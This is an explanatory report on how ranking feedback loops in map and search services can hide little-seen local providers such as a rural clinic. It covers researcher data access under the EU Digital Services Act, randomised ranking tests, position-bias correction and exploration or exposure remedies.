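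Companies have concentrated on other dangers. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated this year's risk assessments, with generative AI and scams also prominent. The new risks they highlight in Google's assessment, which covers Maps, involve people turning to AI when they are thinking about suicide and people forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

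Article 40 of the act treats public and non-public data differently. Companies must let independent researchers use public data, such as search results and reviews, to study systemic risks in the EU. The researchers don't have to belong to an institution or live in the EU, as the European Commission stated in its decision against the social network X (Tech Policy Press, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*). Because the risk must be in the EU, the law could support an audit of practices in rural Germany but not one of shortage areas in the United States.

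Access to public data still varies by company. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out.

Data on clicks and displays is not public, so a researcher who wants it must work at a research organisation and be vetted by a regulator. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides, normally within 80 working days. That country is often Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

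In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying for TikTok data about political content on the day applications opened in late October 2025. They were refused the following February, having failed five of seven criteria. They could not even establish that they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

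By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In a conference talk reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), the social scientist Katrin Weller said that none had succeeded by mid-September and that the risks of search engines need much more research. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Weller described these as superficial, which makes it hard to know what to request.

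The US antitrust case against Google makes that easier, because an applicant could cite the testimony about the records that Glue keeps of each results page. Monthly totals of displays, positions and clicks for a few hundred matched clinics would replace most of the guesswork in an outside audit. The law also lets researchers analyse sensitive records inside a secure system without taking copies away. That would be especially useful for places like the valley, where adding noise to the data and deleting small counts could destroy most of the evidence.

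According to Bruns, researchers have also asked for data from the companies' own tests of new features. These data might be more useful than the click records for detecting a visibility loop, because a company can randomly change a clinic's position in the results without waiting for a rival to close.

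## What tests can a platform run on its own ranking?

A map company can put the valley clinic first for a random half of searches. Because the searches are split at random, any difference in clicks between the two halves, beyond random variation, comes from the clinic's position.

A test like this measures only how position affects clicks. To find out whether fewer clicks then lead to a lower rank, the company has to compare rankings over many rounds of retraining.

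### Changing the order at random

The simplest test is to show nearby doctors in random order to a small share of searchers, perhaps 1%, as Expedia did with hotels. The difference in clicks between first and fifth place then measures position bias. The drawback is that these searchers may find the best doctor at the bottom of the page.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, ran a gentler test on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 and left the rest of the list alone. If the top article gets a third as many clicks in tenth place as in first, about a third as many people look at tenth place. They estimated that people looked at the least-viewed position about 12% as often as the first.

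How a swap affects searchers depends on how good the existing order is. In the earlier example, the directory in first place and the clinic in fifth get a total of 33 clicks from 100 searches. Swapping them would give the clinic 35 and the directory 4, a total of 39, so searchers would gain from the test. But if the listing in fifth place appealed to only 10% of the people who saw it, the swap would cut the total from 29 clicks to 11. The company cannot know beforehand whether a swap will raise or lower the total.

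Swapping neighbouring listings is safer, since exchanging fourth and fifth place hardly changes the page. It also tests directly whether the clinic should move up. If each of the two listings spends half the time in each place, the effect of position cancels out, and the more appealing one should get more clicks. These swaps are less useful for measuring how many people look at fifth place compared with first, because the company would have to multiply four ratios, each with its own error.

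### How long a test takes in the valley

Suppose the company wants to confirm that the clinic, with an appeal of 0.5, really is more appealing than the directory, at 0.4. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the power). The number of looks it needs for each listing is:

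(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

| Position | Looks a month | Time to collect 385 looks |
|---|---|---|
| Valley, fifth place | 10 | More than three years |
| Valley, first place | 70 | Five and a half months |
| City, fifth place | 1,000 | 12 days |

Because the directory gets seven times as many looks as the clinic, about 223 looks at the clinic would be enough, but these would still take almost two years to collect. A swap test, in which the clinic and the directory each come first in half of searches, is quicker. The company can then compare their click rates in first place, which should be 35% for the clinic and 28% for the directory. It needs about 690 searches in each order, which would take 14 months with the valley's traffic and four days with the city query.

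The areas most at risk from a visibility loop are therefore the hardest to test one at a time. The company can pool similar areas instead. Forty valleys with 100 searches a month each would supply enough searches in about ten days.

However, a pooled result describes only the average clinic. Suppose 20 of the 40 clinics have an appeal of 0.7 and the other 20 have 0.3. Their average of 0.5 would beat the directory in the test, but promoting all of them would put a worse listing first in 20 valleys. Pooling can also hide a feedback loop. If ten clinics lose half their exposure and 30 lose none, the average falls by only 12.5%, which could be mistaken for a small decline across all clinics.

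The number of areas also matters, however many searches come from each one. When clinics differ this much, estimating the average for valleys in general from 40 valleys gives a standard error of at least 0.03. With four valleys, the standard error would be at least 0.1, as large as the difference the company wants to detect.

Partial pooling combines a clinic's own record with the average for its group. Suppose similar clinics average 0.5 clicks per look, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the valley clinic gets three clicks from ten looks. Its raw score would be 0.3, but partial pooling would give it 0.44, because the group average counts for as much as 24 looks. This reduces the effect of one bad month on the clinic's score. It also pulls an outstanding clinic towards the average until many more people have seen it.

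### Reusing past ranking changes

A company that often updates its ranking has already moved many listings between positions. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, showed how to use those moves instead of deliberate swaps. They find results that one version of the ranking would put in, for example, third place and another in fifth, then compare the click rates in the two places, adjusting for how often each result was likely to appear in each. The same query does not have to occur twice, and the company does not have to make anyone's results worse on purpose.

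The method assumes that the version a searcher gets is unrelated to what they want. Random assignment guarantees this when two versions run at once. If one version replaces another, the assumption may fail. For example, an update in June might coincide with the arrival of summer visitors, who want a different kind of doctor.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on a search engine for scientific papers, using about 53,000 queries. Half went to three versions of the ranking and half to a swap experiment. The two estimates of position bias were similar, but the one from the ranking versions was more precise. Only 7% of papers had the same position in all three versions, so nearly every paper provided some evidence about position bias.

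Google Drive's file search was a harder case, because two versions gave the same top five results for 75% of queries. The estimates still came close to those from a swap experiment, while raw click rates were far off. That test used 877,689 queries, more than the valley would produce in 700 years.

A map company would therefore have to estimate position bias from many areas together. People in the valley may scroll further than people in a city, so a single position-bias curve could be wrong for them. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to let position bias vary with context. The company could then estimate a separate curve for sparsely populated areas, if those areas together produce enough clicks.

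Once the company has estimated what share of searchers look at each position, it can correct clicks for position before it trains the next model. A click in fifth place, where 10% of searchers look, gets a weight of ten. Joachims and colleagues proved that this reweighting removes position bias on average, as long as the estimates are right and searchers have some chance of seeing every relevant result.

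In their simulations, a model trained on raw clicks hardly improved with more data. With reweighting, the model approached the performance of one trained on human judgments of relevance. When data were scarce, though, raw clicks worked better, as they sometimes did in Demsyn-Jones's simulations. Capping the weights helped but restored some of the bias against low positions. Overestimating how many people look at low positions was also safer than underestimating it.

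Joachims and colleagues then trained a model on about 7,200 real clicks, and it beat the search engine's hand-tuned ranking in a live comparison. That many clicks was enough because the model learned how much weight to give general features of articles and didn't need a separate record for each one. A map company could likewise use data from many valleys to learn how much weight to give distance.

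### Running a frozen model beside a retrained one

A company could measure the effect of retraining by freezing one copy of its current model, continuing to retrain another, and randomly assigning searchers to one or the other. After a year, it would compare the valley clinic's exposure under the two models. The frozen copy would serve as the control, as a model trained only once does in simulations.

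The usual version of such a test can hide the loop, because the retrained model may learn from clicks on both models' rankings. Suppose 99% of searchers get the frozen model and 1% get the retrained one, which learns from everybody's clicks. Nearly all its training data would come from people who never saw its rankings. The test might find almost no loop, even if the retrained model would cause a strong one when serving everyone.

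Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this kind of error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it in a test on a large recommender system that assigned whole countries to one of two algorithms, one of which boosted recently published content. Among the countries without the boost, people engaged more with this content in those whose viewing before the test had overlapped more with viewing in the boosted countries. This suggests that data from the boosted countries had influenced recommendations elsewhere.

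They compared three designs that reduce the problem. Each would have a drawback in a place like the valley.

| Design | How it works | Drawback in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each model trains only on clicks from its own users | Divides an already small number of clicks |
| Separate groups | Similar users all get the same model | Needs many comparable valleys |
| Separate users and listings | Each group of users sees only its own share of the listings | Hides the only clinic from half the residents |

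Separating the data can also introduce an error, because training on less data may harm one model more than the other. Keeping the two test groups the same size, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison, reduces this problem. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes training both models on shared data, but giving less weight in each model's training to data that its own recommendations would probably not have produced. To do this, the company has to estimate how likely each model was to make each recommendation.

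For clinics, assigning whole valleys to one model or the other makes the most sense. If neighbours had different models, a patient who found a clinic through one model could leave a review that raised the clinic's rank in the other. The retrained model would also have to learn only from valleys in its own group.

Even a clean comparison would mix two effects. Freezing a model shuts out feedback from its own rankings, but also new information about real changes, such as a new practice in town or a doctor whose care has got worse. If the clinic ranks lower under the retrained model, the reason may be that the retrained model uses more current information.

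A third model could separate the two. The company would retrain it as often as the second, but only on clicks from searches that showed results in random order. It would keep up with real changes without learning from the effects of its own rankings. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) gives the principle that if new training data do not depend on the system's decisions, retraining creates no loop through the model. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) likewise uses a recommender that makes random suggestions as its comparison without a feedback loop. Searches with randomly ordered results supply far fewer clicks, so for a fair test the company would have to limit the second model to the same number.

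The test would also have to run for a long time. In the Boston simulation, losses kept growing over three years. Zalando's live test of its position-bias correction lasted several weeks, which is long enough to detect a change in clicks but probably not a slow loop. None of the research described here compared frozen and retrained models in live use for local services.

### Tracking exposure after each retraining

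A company knows where it placed every listing, so it can track exposure without waiting for clicks. After each retraining, it can combine the clinic's positions with the position-bias curve to estimate how many views the clinic gets per 100 local searches. It can then average these estimates by type of area and count the clinics that now get almost no views. Weng and colleagues did something similar in their simulations, recounting the lost venues every week.

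This is more practical in the valley than testing the clinic's appeal, because even a search without a click provides a measurement. It is also inexpensive and doesn't change anyone's search results.

However, a platform cannot tell from a falling line alone what caused the decline. Suppose that over 12 retrainings, exposure in quiet areas falls from 10 looks per 100 searches to 6, while in matched areas with a frozen model it falls from 10 to 9. New competitors and other outside changes could account for the one look lost in both groups, leaving three to attribute to retraining.

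The company should fix the list of clinics at the start of the test. If it averaged only the clinics still in the results, the average could rise because the least visible ones had dropped out. It should also record total views, because views per search can stay level while residents give up searching.

### Looking for a loop in old logs

A company that has run no experiments may still have years of ratings and clicks to analyze. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate a recommender's influence from people's own preferences using a single snapshot of ratings. They treated the observed ratings as the sum of the ratings people would have given anyway and those the recommender caused.

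Countless splits would give the same total, so the method depends on strong assumptions:

- The recommender suggests items similar to those people have already rated.
- People follow its suggestions at some average rate.
- The recommender barely changes each person's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings.
- Each further round of influence is weaker than the last by a constant factor.
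- The influence never grows large enough to swamp people's own preferences.

Under these assumptions, a recommender exaggerates the strongest patterns in the ratings, such as a large group of people liking the same films. The method shrinks those patterns the most. At the setting Sinha and colleagues used for real data, it reduces a pattern's strength from 5 to about 0.9, but from 0.5 to only about 0.4. Ratings that shift in an unusual way when the patterns shrink probably came from recommendations.

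The method flagged 4% to 5% of ratings in data from Jester, a joke-rating service that had no recommender, and 27% in data from Netflix. It also flagged 11% in one Music Lab experiment and 15% in another with stronger social influence. These differences are in the expected direction, but the method also flagged more ratings for wine and beer than for food, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that shared tastes for features such as a wine's age or a beer's alcohol content can produce patterns that look like a recommender's influence.

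The method is a poor fit for the valley clinic. It assumes that the recommender's influence stays limited, which rules out a runaway loop from the start. The analysis also left out Netflix titles with fewer than 100 ratings and MovieLens films with fewer than 50, and the clinic has three reviews.

In *DPR*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose a newer way to correct logged data. They assume that all items start with equal exposure and that each round multiplies an item's exposure according to its relevance. They then estimate each item's accumulated exposure from its number of interactions. This risks treating a good clinic as overexposed because many people chose it. When they gradually replaced a recommender's data with randomly collected data in one experiment, recommendations improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that some of a recommender's influence on exposure is useful.

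Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, looked for signs of a feedback loop in a model's accuracy. In a simulation, a model estimated house prices, and some buyers and sellers agreed on prices close to the estimates. Those prices became training data. When enough people followed the estimates closely, the model's accuracy on new sales rose towards 100%, although it had learned nothing more about houses. A simple model overtook a more sophisticated one that had started out more accurate.

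Khritankov therefore suggests keeping a simple baseline model and watching its accuracy over time. If the accuracy keeps rising for no obvious reason, people's behaviour may be starting to follow the predictions. The test is reliable only if nothing else has made behaviour easier to predict. If two of the practices in town closed, for instance, clicks in the valley would become more predictable without any feedback loop.

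A feedback loop can also make predictions less accurate. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, found that errors shrank towards zero when everyone copied the predictions exactly. Errors grew without limit when everyone used the predictions but strayed widely from them, and stayed about the same when only 10% of the data came from people using the predictions. A company should therefore be as suspicious of steadily growing errors as of shrinking ones. These experiments used artificial data and simple linear models, so this warning sign has not yet been shown to work on a real ranking.

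Khritankov thought that large web search engines mostly escaped this problem unless they personalised results, because they depend on data outside their control. The later testimony about Google's use of clicks makes that doubtful. Recent research has relied more on simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues, who simulated shopping and music in 2026, say loops are hard to study directly because access to company data is limited and observation periods are short.

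### Why accuracy tests miss the loop

Engineers usually test a model offline before launch by hiding some recorded clicks or visits and checking how well the model predicts them. If the clicks come from an existing ranking, the test favors models that produce similar rankings.

In the valley example, 28 of the 33 recorded clicks went to the directory and five to the clinic. A model that ranks the directory first therefore matches 85% of the clicks with its top result, and one that ranks the clinic first matches 15%. Yet in live use, the model that ranks the clinic first would get 39 clicks per 100 searches, against 33 for the other. The test puts the two models in the wrong order unless its clicks are reweighted by position.

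Engineers can avoid this bias by testing on behaviour recorded before any recommender acted, but such a test cannot show what the model will change. Weng and colleagues compared accuracy on real visits with the results of their simulations. In Boston, the most accurate algorithm was UR-POI, which relies on a person's own past visits. It scored 0.322 on a scale from 0 to 1, while ItemKNN scored 0.308. A company that chose UR-POI over ItemKNN would score about 4% higher on the test but, in the simulations, lose more than twice as many venues after three years of retraining. A less accurate algorithm does not necessarily lose fewer venues, since the Markov algorithm scored only 0.066 and lost slightly more than UR-POI.

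An accuracy test can also miss the benefit of a correction. Zalando first tested its position-bias correction offline, using clicks reweighted by position. Dzhoha and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy, but the average popularity of the top six items fell by 4.3%. In the live test that followed, the share of the catalogue that accounted for a tenth of all interactions rose by 3.1%.

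Repeated testing can make the problem worse when the model influences the outcomes it predicts. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) presents a theoretical model in which an algorithm's confidence and buyers' and sellers' reliance on it reinforce each other. Sale prices can then drift away from what homes are worth while the algorithm appears accurate. A ranking model may likewise be correct in predicting that few people will click on the valley clinic, because it has put the clinic where few people look.

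Weng and colleagues recommend simulating the feedback loop with real movement data before launch and reporting both accuracy and the number of venues that lose all their visits. A company that already shows some searchers results in random order could also score its models on the clicks from those searches, which its own ranking did not influence. If it randomized 1% of searches, one randomized search a month would come from the valley.

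## What weakens the loop, and what does it cost?

A company can weaken a visibility loop by showing little-seen places more often, by collecting better evidence about them, or by ranking them partly on information that doesn't come from clicks. Large platforms already do versions of all three. Their published results come mostly from videos, images and shopping, where a poor suggestion wastes a few seconds, but one could do more harm to someone looking for a doctor.

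### Moving less-visited places up the list

Weng and colleagues tested a remedy called tail-boost in their simulation of Boston. It keeps the company's existing algorithm and adjusts the scores before anyone sees the list:

new score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × bonus

The bonus comes from 1 ÷ log(2 + n), where n is the number of simulated residents who visited the venue in the previous four months, so venues with fewer visitors get a larger bonus. The program rescales the original scores and the bonuses to a range of 0 to 1, and λ sets how much the bonus counts.

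Suppose a search in the valley finds four town practices with scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the local clinic with a score of 2. In the past four months the practices had 400, 300, 200 and 100 visitors, and the clinic had three. If λ is 0.4, the clinic rises from fifth place to third.

For each algorithm, Weng and colleagues chose the strongest setting they had simulated that lowered the algorithm's offline accuracy (its score for predicting real visits) by no more than 15%.

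| Algorithm | Accuracy lost | Venues unvisited without tail-boost | Venues unvisited with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 11.3% | 46% | 19% | 58% |
| ItemKNN | 13.7% | 21% | 10% | 54% |
| UserKNN | 13.5% | 62% | 15% | 75% |
| Markov | 14.5% | 47% | 13% | 73% |

The results with tail-boost come from one simulation per algorithm. Compared with the trained-once control, the retrained system with tail-boost left fewer venues unvisited under UserKNN, about the same share under Markov, and somewhat more under the other two algorithms.

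Changing the order of the list was enough to produce the benefit. Tail-boost changes the order but also makes the scores more even, which could lead simulated residents to spread their choices. Weng and colleagues therefore tested a version under ItemKNN and UserKNN that changed the order but kept the original chance of choosing each position. This version worked at least as well. That is encouraging for a real company, which controls the order of its results but not how people choose from them.

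xQuAD, a method originally designed to diversify web search results, had little effect even though it tailors the remedy to each person. It matches the share of less popular venues in each person's list to the share in their own history. Under ItemKNN and UserKNN, its effect on the number of unvisited venues ranged from an 8.7% reduction to a 0.9% increase. Less popular venues make up only a small part of people's past visits, so a list that matches this share contains few such venues. For example, someone in the valley who has always driven to town would keep seeing town practices.

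Tail-boost may give some users worse results. The accuracy figures don't settle this, because they measure how well a list predicts where people went before, and people may like a place they have never tried. The simulation doesn't measure whether people liked the places they visited. Weng and colleagues checked whether tail-boost sent people to places where their own income group was a small minority, which people tend to avoid. The share of venues where a person's own group made up at least half of the visitors fell by 7.9% under ItemKNN but rose under the other three algorithms.

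A remedy may not always reduce accuracy. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) adds invented users to the training data to give less-visited places more exposure. It reports fairer results on nearly all its datasets and better accuracy on most. However, Weng and colleagues point out that earlier remedies for venues had been tested only outside the feedback loop.

The more serious problem for clinics is that the bonus does not depend on quality. A clinic with three visitors gets the same bonus whether it is excellent, poor or closed since last month. The simulation could not measure the harm of recommending closed venues, because its venues never close. The danger is greater in a short list. In the valley example, any λ above 0.5 puts the clinic first however low its original score, because it gets the full bonus and the top practice gets none. The setting chosen for UR-POI in Boston was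 0.55, so a company could not safely copy a setting from a city to a valley.

### Rules about exposure

A company can also set a rule for how much exposure each listing should receive. Singh and Joachims (2018) gave this idea a general mathematical form in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*. In their example, an employer sees six job applicants. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance puts all the men above all the women, so a very small difference in relevance becomes a large difference in exposure. The women get 30% less exposure according to the paper, but about 45% less by its formula for position bias.

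Singh and Joachims describe three rules. Groups could get equal average exposure, exposure in proportion to their relevance, or clicks in proportion to their relevance. One fixed list usually cannot satisfy any of these, so the system chooses at random among several lists that together satisfy the rule on average.

Equal exposure lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4% when the applicants were nearly equally relevant. But the rule ignores relevance, so it would produce the same lists if the women's relevance scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. About every second result would then be almost useless to the employer.

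Giving each result exposure in proportion to its relevance is safer, but only if the relevance estimates are right. In the earlier example, the national directory has an appeal of 0.4 and the valley clinic 0.5, and they share 80 looks per 100 searches. A proportional rule would give the clinic about 44 of those looks by putting it first in 57% of searches. Total clicks would be about 36, compared with 33 under the present order and 39 if the clinic always came first. If the company instead judged relevance by raw clicks, 28 against five, the rule would preserve most of the bias, giving the clinic only 12 looks, two more than it gets now.

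A guaranteed minimum avoids this because it doesn't depend on the estimate. To give the clinic at least 20 looks per 100 searches, the app would put it first in one out of six searches. Searchers would then make one more click per 100 searches than they do now if the clinic's appeal is 0.5, and three fewer if it is 0.1.

The right minimum exposure is hard to choose. *Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (2023) models providers who leave the platform if it shows them too rarely in a given period, such as a month. If the platform doesn't know how much exposure each provider needs, its losses inevitably grow in proportion to time. A map company seldom knows how many patients a clinic needs to stay open, so it would have to ask the clinic.

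Exposure guarantees already exist on a large scale. *Multi-channel Integrated Recommendation with Exposure Constraints* (2023) describes a system on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, that guarantees exposure to the different channels supplying its products, including one with a lower click rate than the others. The system tends to place weaker items further down, which limits the harm to shoppers but can also make the guarantee much less valuable. If a map company counted every appearance equally, it could meet its quota by leaving the valley clinic in fifth place, where it gets a seventh as many looks as in first, so a useful rule would count looks instead of appearances.

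A guarantee of exposure would also need to cover a long enough period. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that a single short list offers too few chances of exposure to be fair to everyone. The valley has about three searches a day for a doctor, so a guarantee of one first place in six makes sense over a month but not over a day.

Someone has to decide which listings deserve the guarantee, and the choice can do harm. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey, notes that different definitions of fairness produce quite different rankings. In abortion searches, for example, crisis pregnancy centres outnumbered abortion clinics by about five to one at the time of the audit by Mejova and colleagues, so equal exposure for every facility would have given the centres 83% of the total. Google's results, which listed mostly abortion clinics, were far better.

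A ranking based on clicks already favours some providers over others, so a company that leaves it unchanged is still choosing which providers to favour. The company could make that choice easier to challenge by publishing its ranking rule and basing it on a public measure of need, such as HRSA's designated shortage areas. It would still have to decide which services count as equivalent, and people will disagree about that.

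### Trials for little-seen items

Exploration usually has an immediate downside, and its benefits may appear only months later, so ordinary tests tend to underestimate its value. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes tests designed at Google to measure the delayed benefit on one of the largest short-video platforms.

In the main test, Su and colleagues split the users and the videos into two groups, so that videos discovered by one group of users could not appear in the other group's recommendations. One group got the usual recommendations. The other also had slots reserved for new videos and videos with few positive interactions. Once a video had enough positive interactions, it was no longer eligible for these slots and had to compete normally. They then counted how many videos went on to succeed.

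The exploration group had 119% more videos that received over 100 further positive interactions within a week, and 58.5% more that received over 1,000. Over three months, it had about 50% more videos at each of the higher thresholds, including 10 million interactions. Many videos had evidently needed only a first audience to succeed, and their gains continued after the help ended.

This is evidence from a live platform that early exposure affects later success, which is necessary for a visibility loop. It does not show that retraining had been pushing those videos down. Part of the benefit also came from creators, who produced more successful videos when the platform helped them find an audience. The valley's doctor cannot respond to greater visibility in a similar way, by opening more clinics.

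In a second experiment, Su and colleagues tested whether users benefit from a larger pool of successful videos by hiding a random share of all videos from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to how much the pool had shrunk, and the loss grew over time. They infer that enlarging the pool would make users more satisfied, but acknowledge that the benefit may level off once the pool is large enough.

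Reserved slots are a blunt method because they help every new or little-seen item equally. An alternative is to draw each item's score at random from its range of plausible values, then rank the items by those scores. If the valley clinic's estimated appeal is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.16, and a town practice's is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.016, the clinic would rank above the practice in about 27% of searches. A city clinic with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.016 would almost never do so. The method therefore gives items extra exposure when there is little evidence about them, and gradually withdraws it as evidence accumulates.

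When Su and colleagues tested a version of this for six weeks, positive interactions with new videos rose by 1% to 3%, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a much smaller live test with research paper recommendations. Random draws made exposure more equal without significantly changing engagement, but such a small test could easily have missed a modest loss in engagement.

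Newer systems try to waste less exposure. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kwai, a video app with over 100 million users, picks 200 suitable viewers for each new video. The company set aside 2% of exposure for this. In a week-long test, the first version raised the number of new videos reaching 1,000 exposures by 11.7% over the previous system, which already boosted new videos. Daily users and watch time did not fall. However, Kwai can show a video to 200 people who never asked for it, while a map app has to wait for people to search, and people in the valley take two months to make 200 searches for a doctor.

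Google has also tried filtering out poorly matched viewers. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that withholds a new video from a user if the predicted chance of satisfaction is more than two standard deviations below the video's average. In a live test, exploratory impressions fell by 20%, while the number of videos the system could go on to recommend rose by 10%.

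The filter needs data to work well. Suppose three of the first ten people to see the valley clinic are satisfied. With a neutral starting assumption, the filter would exclude only people whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below about 7%. If 300 of 1,000 people were satisfied with a city clinic, the cut-off would be about 27%. The app would therefore show the valley clinic to more people who are a poor match for it, and each exploratory impression would give the app less information.

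A related Google system uses predictions to allocate exploratory traffic among items. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, report that the system made more new content discoverable. Predicted popularity would be a poor guide to which clinics deserve exploratory traffic, because a clinic serving 300 people who have no other doctor will never be popular.

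### Exploration in search

An irrelevant result matters more in search than in a video feed because the person has asked for something specific. Pinterest, an image-sharing site with over half a billion users, has tried exploration in both settings. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a visibility loop that affects new content but reports no separate measurement of it.

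Pinterest adds a bonus to the score of each little-seen image:

bonus = α ÷ √(1 + β × number of impressions)

Here α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how quickly it shrinks. In search, an image must also meet a minimum relevance threshold to get the bonus, and more relevant images get a larger one. A map app could similarly require a clinic to be open, offer the right service and be within a reasonable distance.

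A map app that used the same formula would need to define an impression carefully. The valley clinic appears in fifth place 100 times a month, but only ten people look at it. If β were 0.03, counting every appearance would halve the clinic's bonus in a month, while counting only looks would reduce it by 12%. At the bottom of the page, where one searcher in 200 looks, a listing could lose its bonus before the app had collected any useful data about it.

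The bonus was one of many changes that Pinterest made from 2024 onwards. Together they raised engagement with little-explored content by 37% in the home feed, 27% in related images and 13% in search, compared with users who did not get the changes. The number of successful content providers also nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, but because this compares one year with the next, other changes at the company could have contributed.

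The gain in search may have been smaller partly because search has a stricter standard of relevance. One technique pushed the model to score new and old content more alike. It worked well for related images, but at full strength it made search results significantly less relevant, so Pinterest had to use it much more cautiously in search.

A trial also needs a rule for when to stop. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) proposes guaranteeing each newcomer a fixed amount of exposure whatever its early results, then continuing to promote it only if it reaches a published threshold. For example, a clinic might pass if at least 40% of the people who look at its listing click on it. In theory, this gives newcomers a reason to invest in quality, but the trial has to be long enough to distinguish good newcomers from bad ones.

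| Length of trial | Chance that a clinic with an appeal of 0.5 fails | Chance that a clinic with an appeal of 0.3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 looks | 17% | 35% |
| 100 looks | 2% | 2% |

If the app put the valley clinic first in every search, the clinic would get 100 looks in about six weeks. Compared with keeping the directory first, searchers would make about nine fewer clicks in total if the clinic's appeal were 0.3, and about nine more if it were 0.5. Losing nine clicks is minor compared with the benefit of correcting a ranking that might otherwise stay wrong for years. But a poor choice of doctor can harm a patient much more than a wasted click, so a trial should include only clinics that have already passed basic checks.

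### Evidence that does not come from clicks

Some of those checks can use information that doesn't depend on past clicks or rankings. A licensing register can confirm that a clinic exists and what it is allowed to do. The clinic's address gives its distance from each searcher, and its opening hours show whether anyone will be there.

Similarly, Pinterest receives past sales figures from many merchants, so products new to the site can start with a sales record from elsewhere. A clinic's number of registered patients could serve the same purpose. Pinterest also randomly hides engagement figures from its ranking model during training so that the model learns to rely more on content. Gudmundsson and colleagues found that models trained this way gave past engagement less weight.

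Ranking systems can penalise items for missing information. At Pinterest, some of the data describing an image takes time to compute, and filling the gap with a simple default value heavily penalised new images. The company now uses values drawn from the range typical of other images. A map app could likewise avoid ranking a clinic as though it were closed when its hours are missing. But guessing the hours could send someone on a 40-minute drive to a closed clinic, so the app should label the hours as unknown and have someone phone the clinic.

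Registers also have gaps. Mejova and colleagues found no complete public list of abortion clinics, because protesters often target the clinics and some attacks have been deadly. A company could verify such clinics confidentially, but the clinics would have to trust it with the information.

Verification also protects against spam. A bonus for little-seen listings invites abuse because a fake business has no visitors either, and Mejova and colleagues note that search engines already struggle with spammers and scammers. Requiring listings to appear in a register before they receive the bonus would block the crudest fakes, but it would not by itself stop a real organisation from misrepresenting itself. Google once removed advertisements by crisis pregnancy centres for breaking its rules against deceptive ads, a judgement that required someone to examine what the centres offered.

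A fixed panel goes further by showing a resource regardless of past clicks, as Google does with suicide helplines. A box for the nearest open clinic would keep the valley doctor visible, but it would also push the ordinary results down, making it harder for people who would be better off with a practice in town to find one. Panels therefore suit urgent needs with a fairly clear answer, such as finding the nearest emergency department, better than they suit choosing a family doctor. They also need maintenance, as the missing helpline box for searches in Telugu showed.

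When no suitable provider is nearby, a map app could widen its search until it finds the service the person asked for, and show the distance clearly, instead of filling the list with other kinds of business nearby. Google's map results could have shown people in Joplin the abortion clinic 70 miles away this way. The journey would have been no easier, but they would at least have known that the clinic existed.

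The same rule could harm the valley clinic, because widening the search there brings in town practices that can push it down the results. A company could reduce that risk by listing suitable local providers first and distant ones below them. Some residents would then have to scroll past a clinic they do not want, but this seems a minor inconvenience when there is only one.

### What ranking cannot supply

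All these remedies redistribute attention among existing providers, so they cannot supply the doctors that shortage areas lack. At best, better visibility might bring a struggling clinic enough patients to stay open.

Greater exposure can make access worse if a clinic is full, because a doctor has a limited number of appointments, unlike a video that any number of people can watch. If the valley clinic has a two-month wait, moving it to first place may only lengthen the queue. The app would serve people better by showing the wait and listing the nearest practice that is accepting patients. If the doctor retires and nobody takes over, the app can only remove the listing quickly and direct people to the next nearest clinic.
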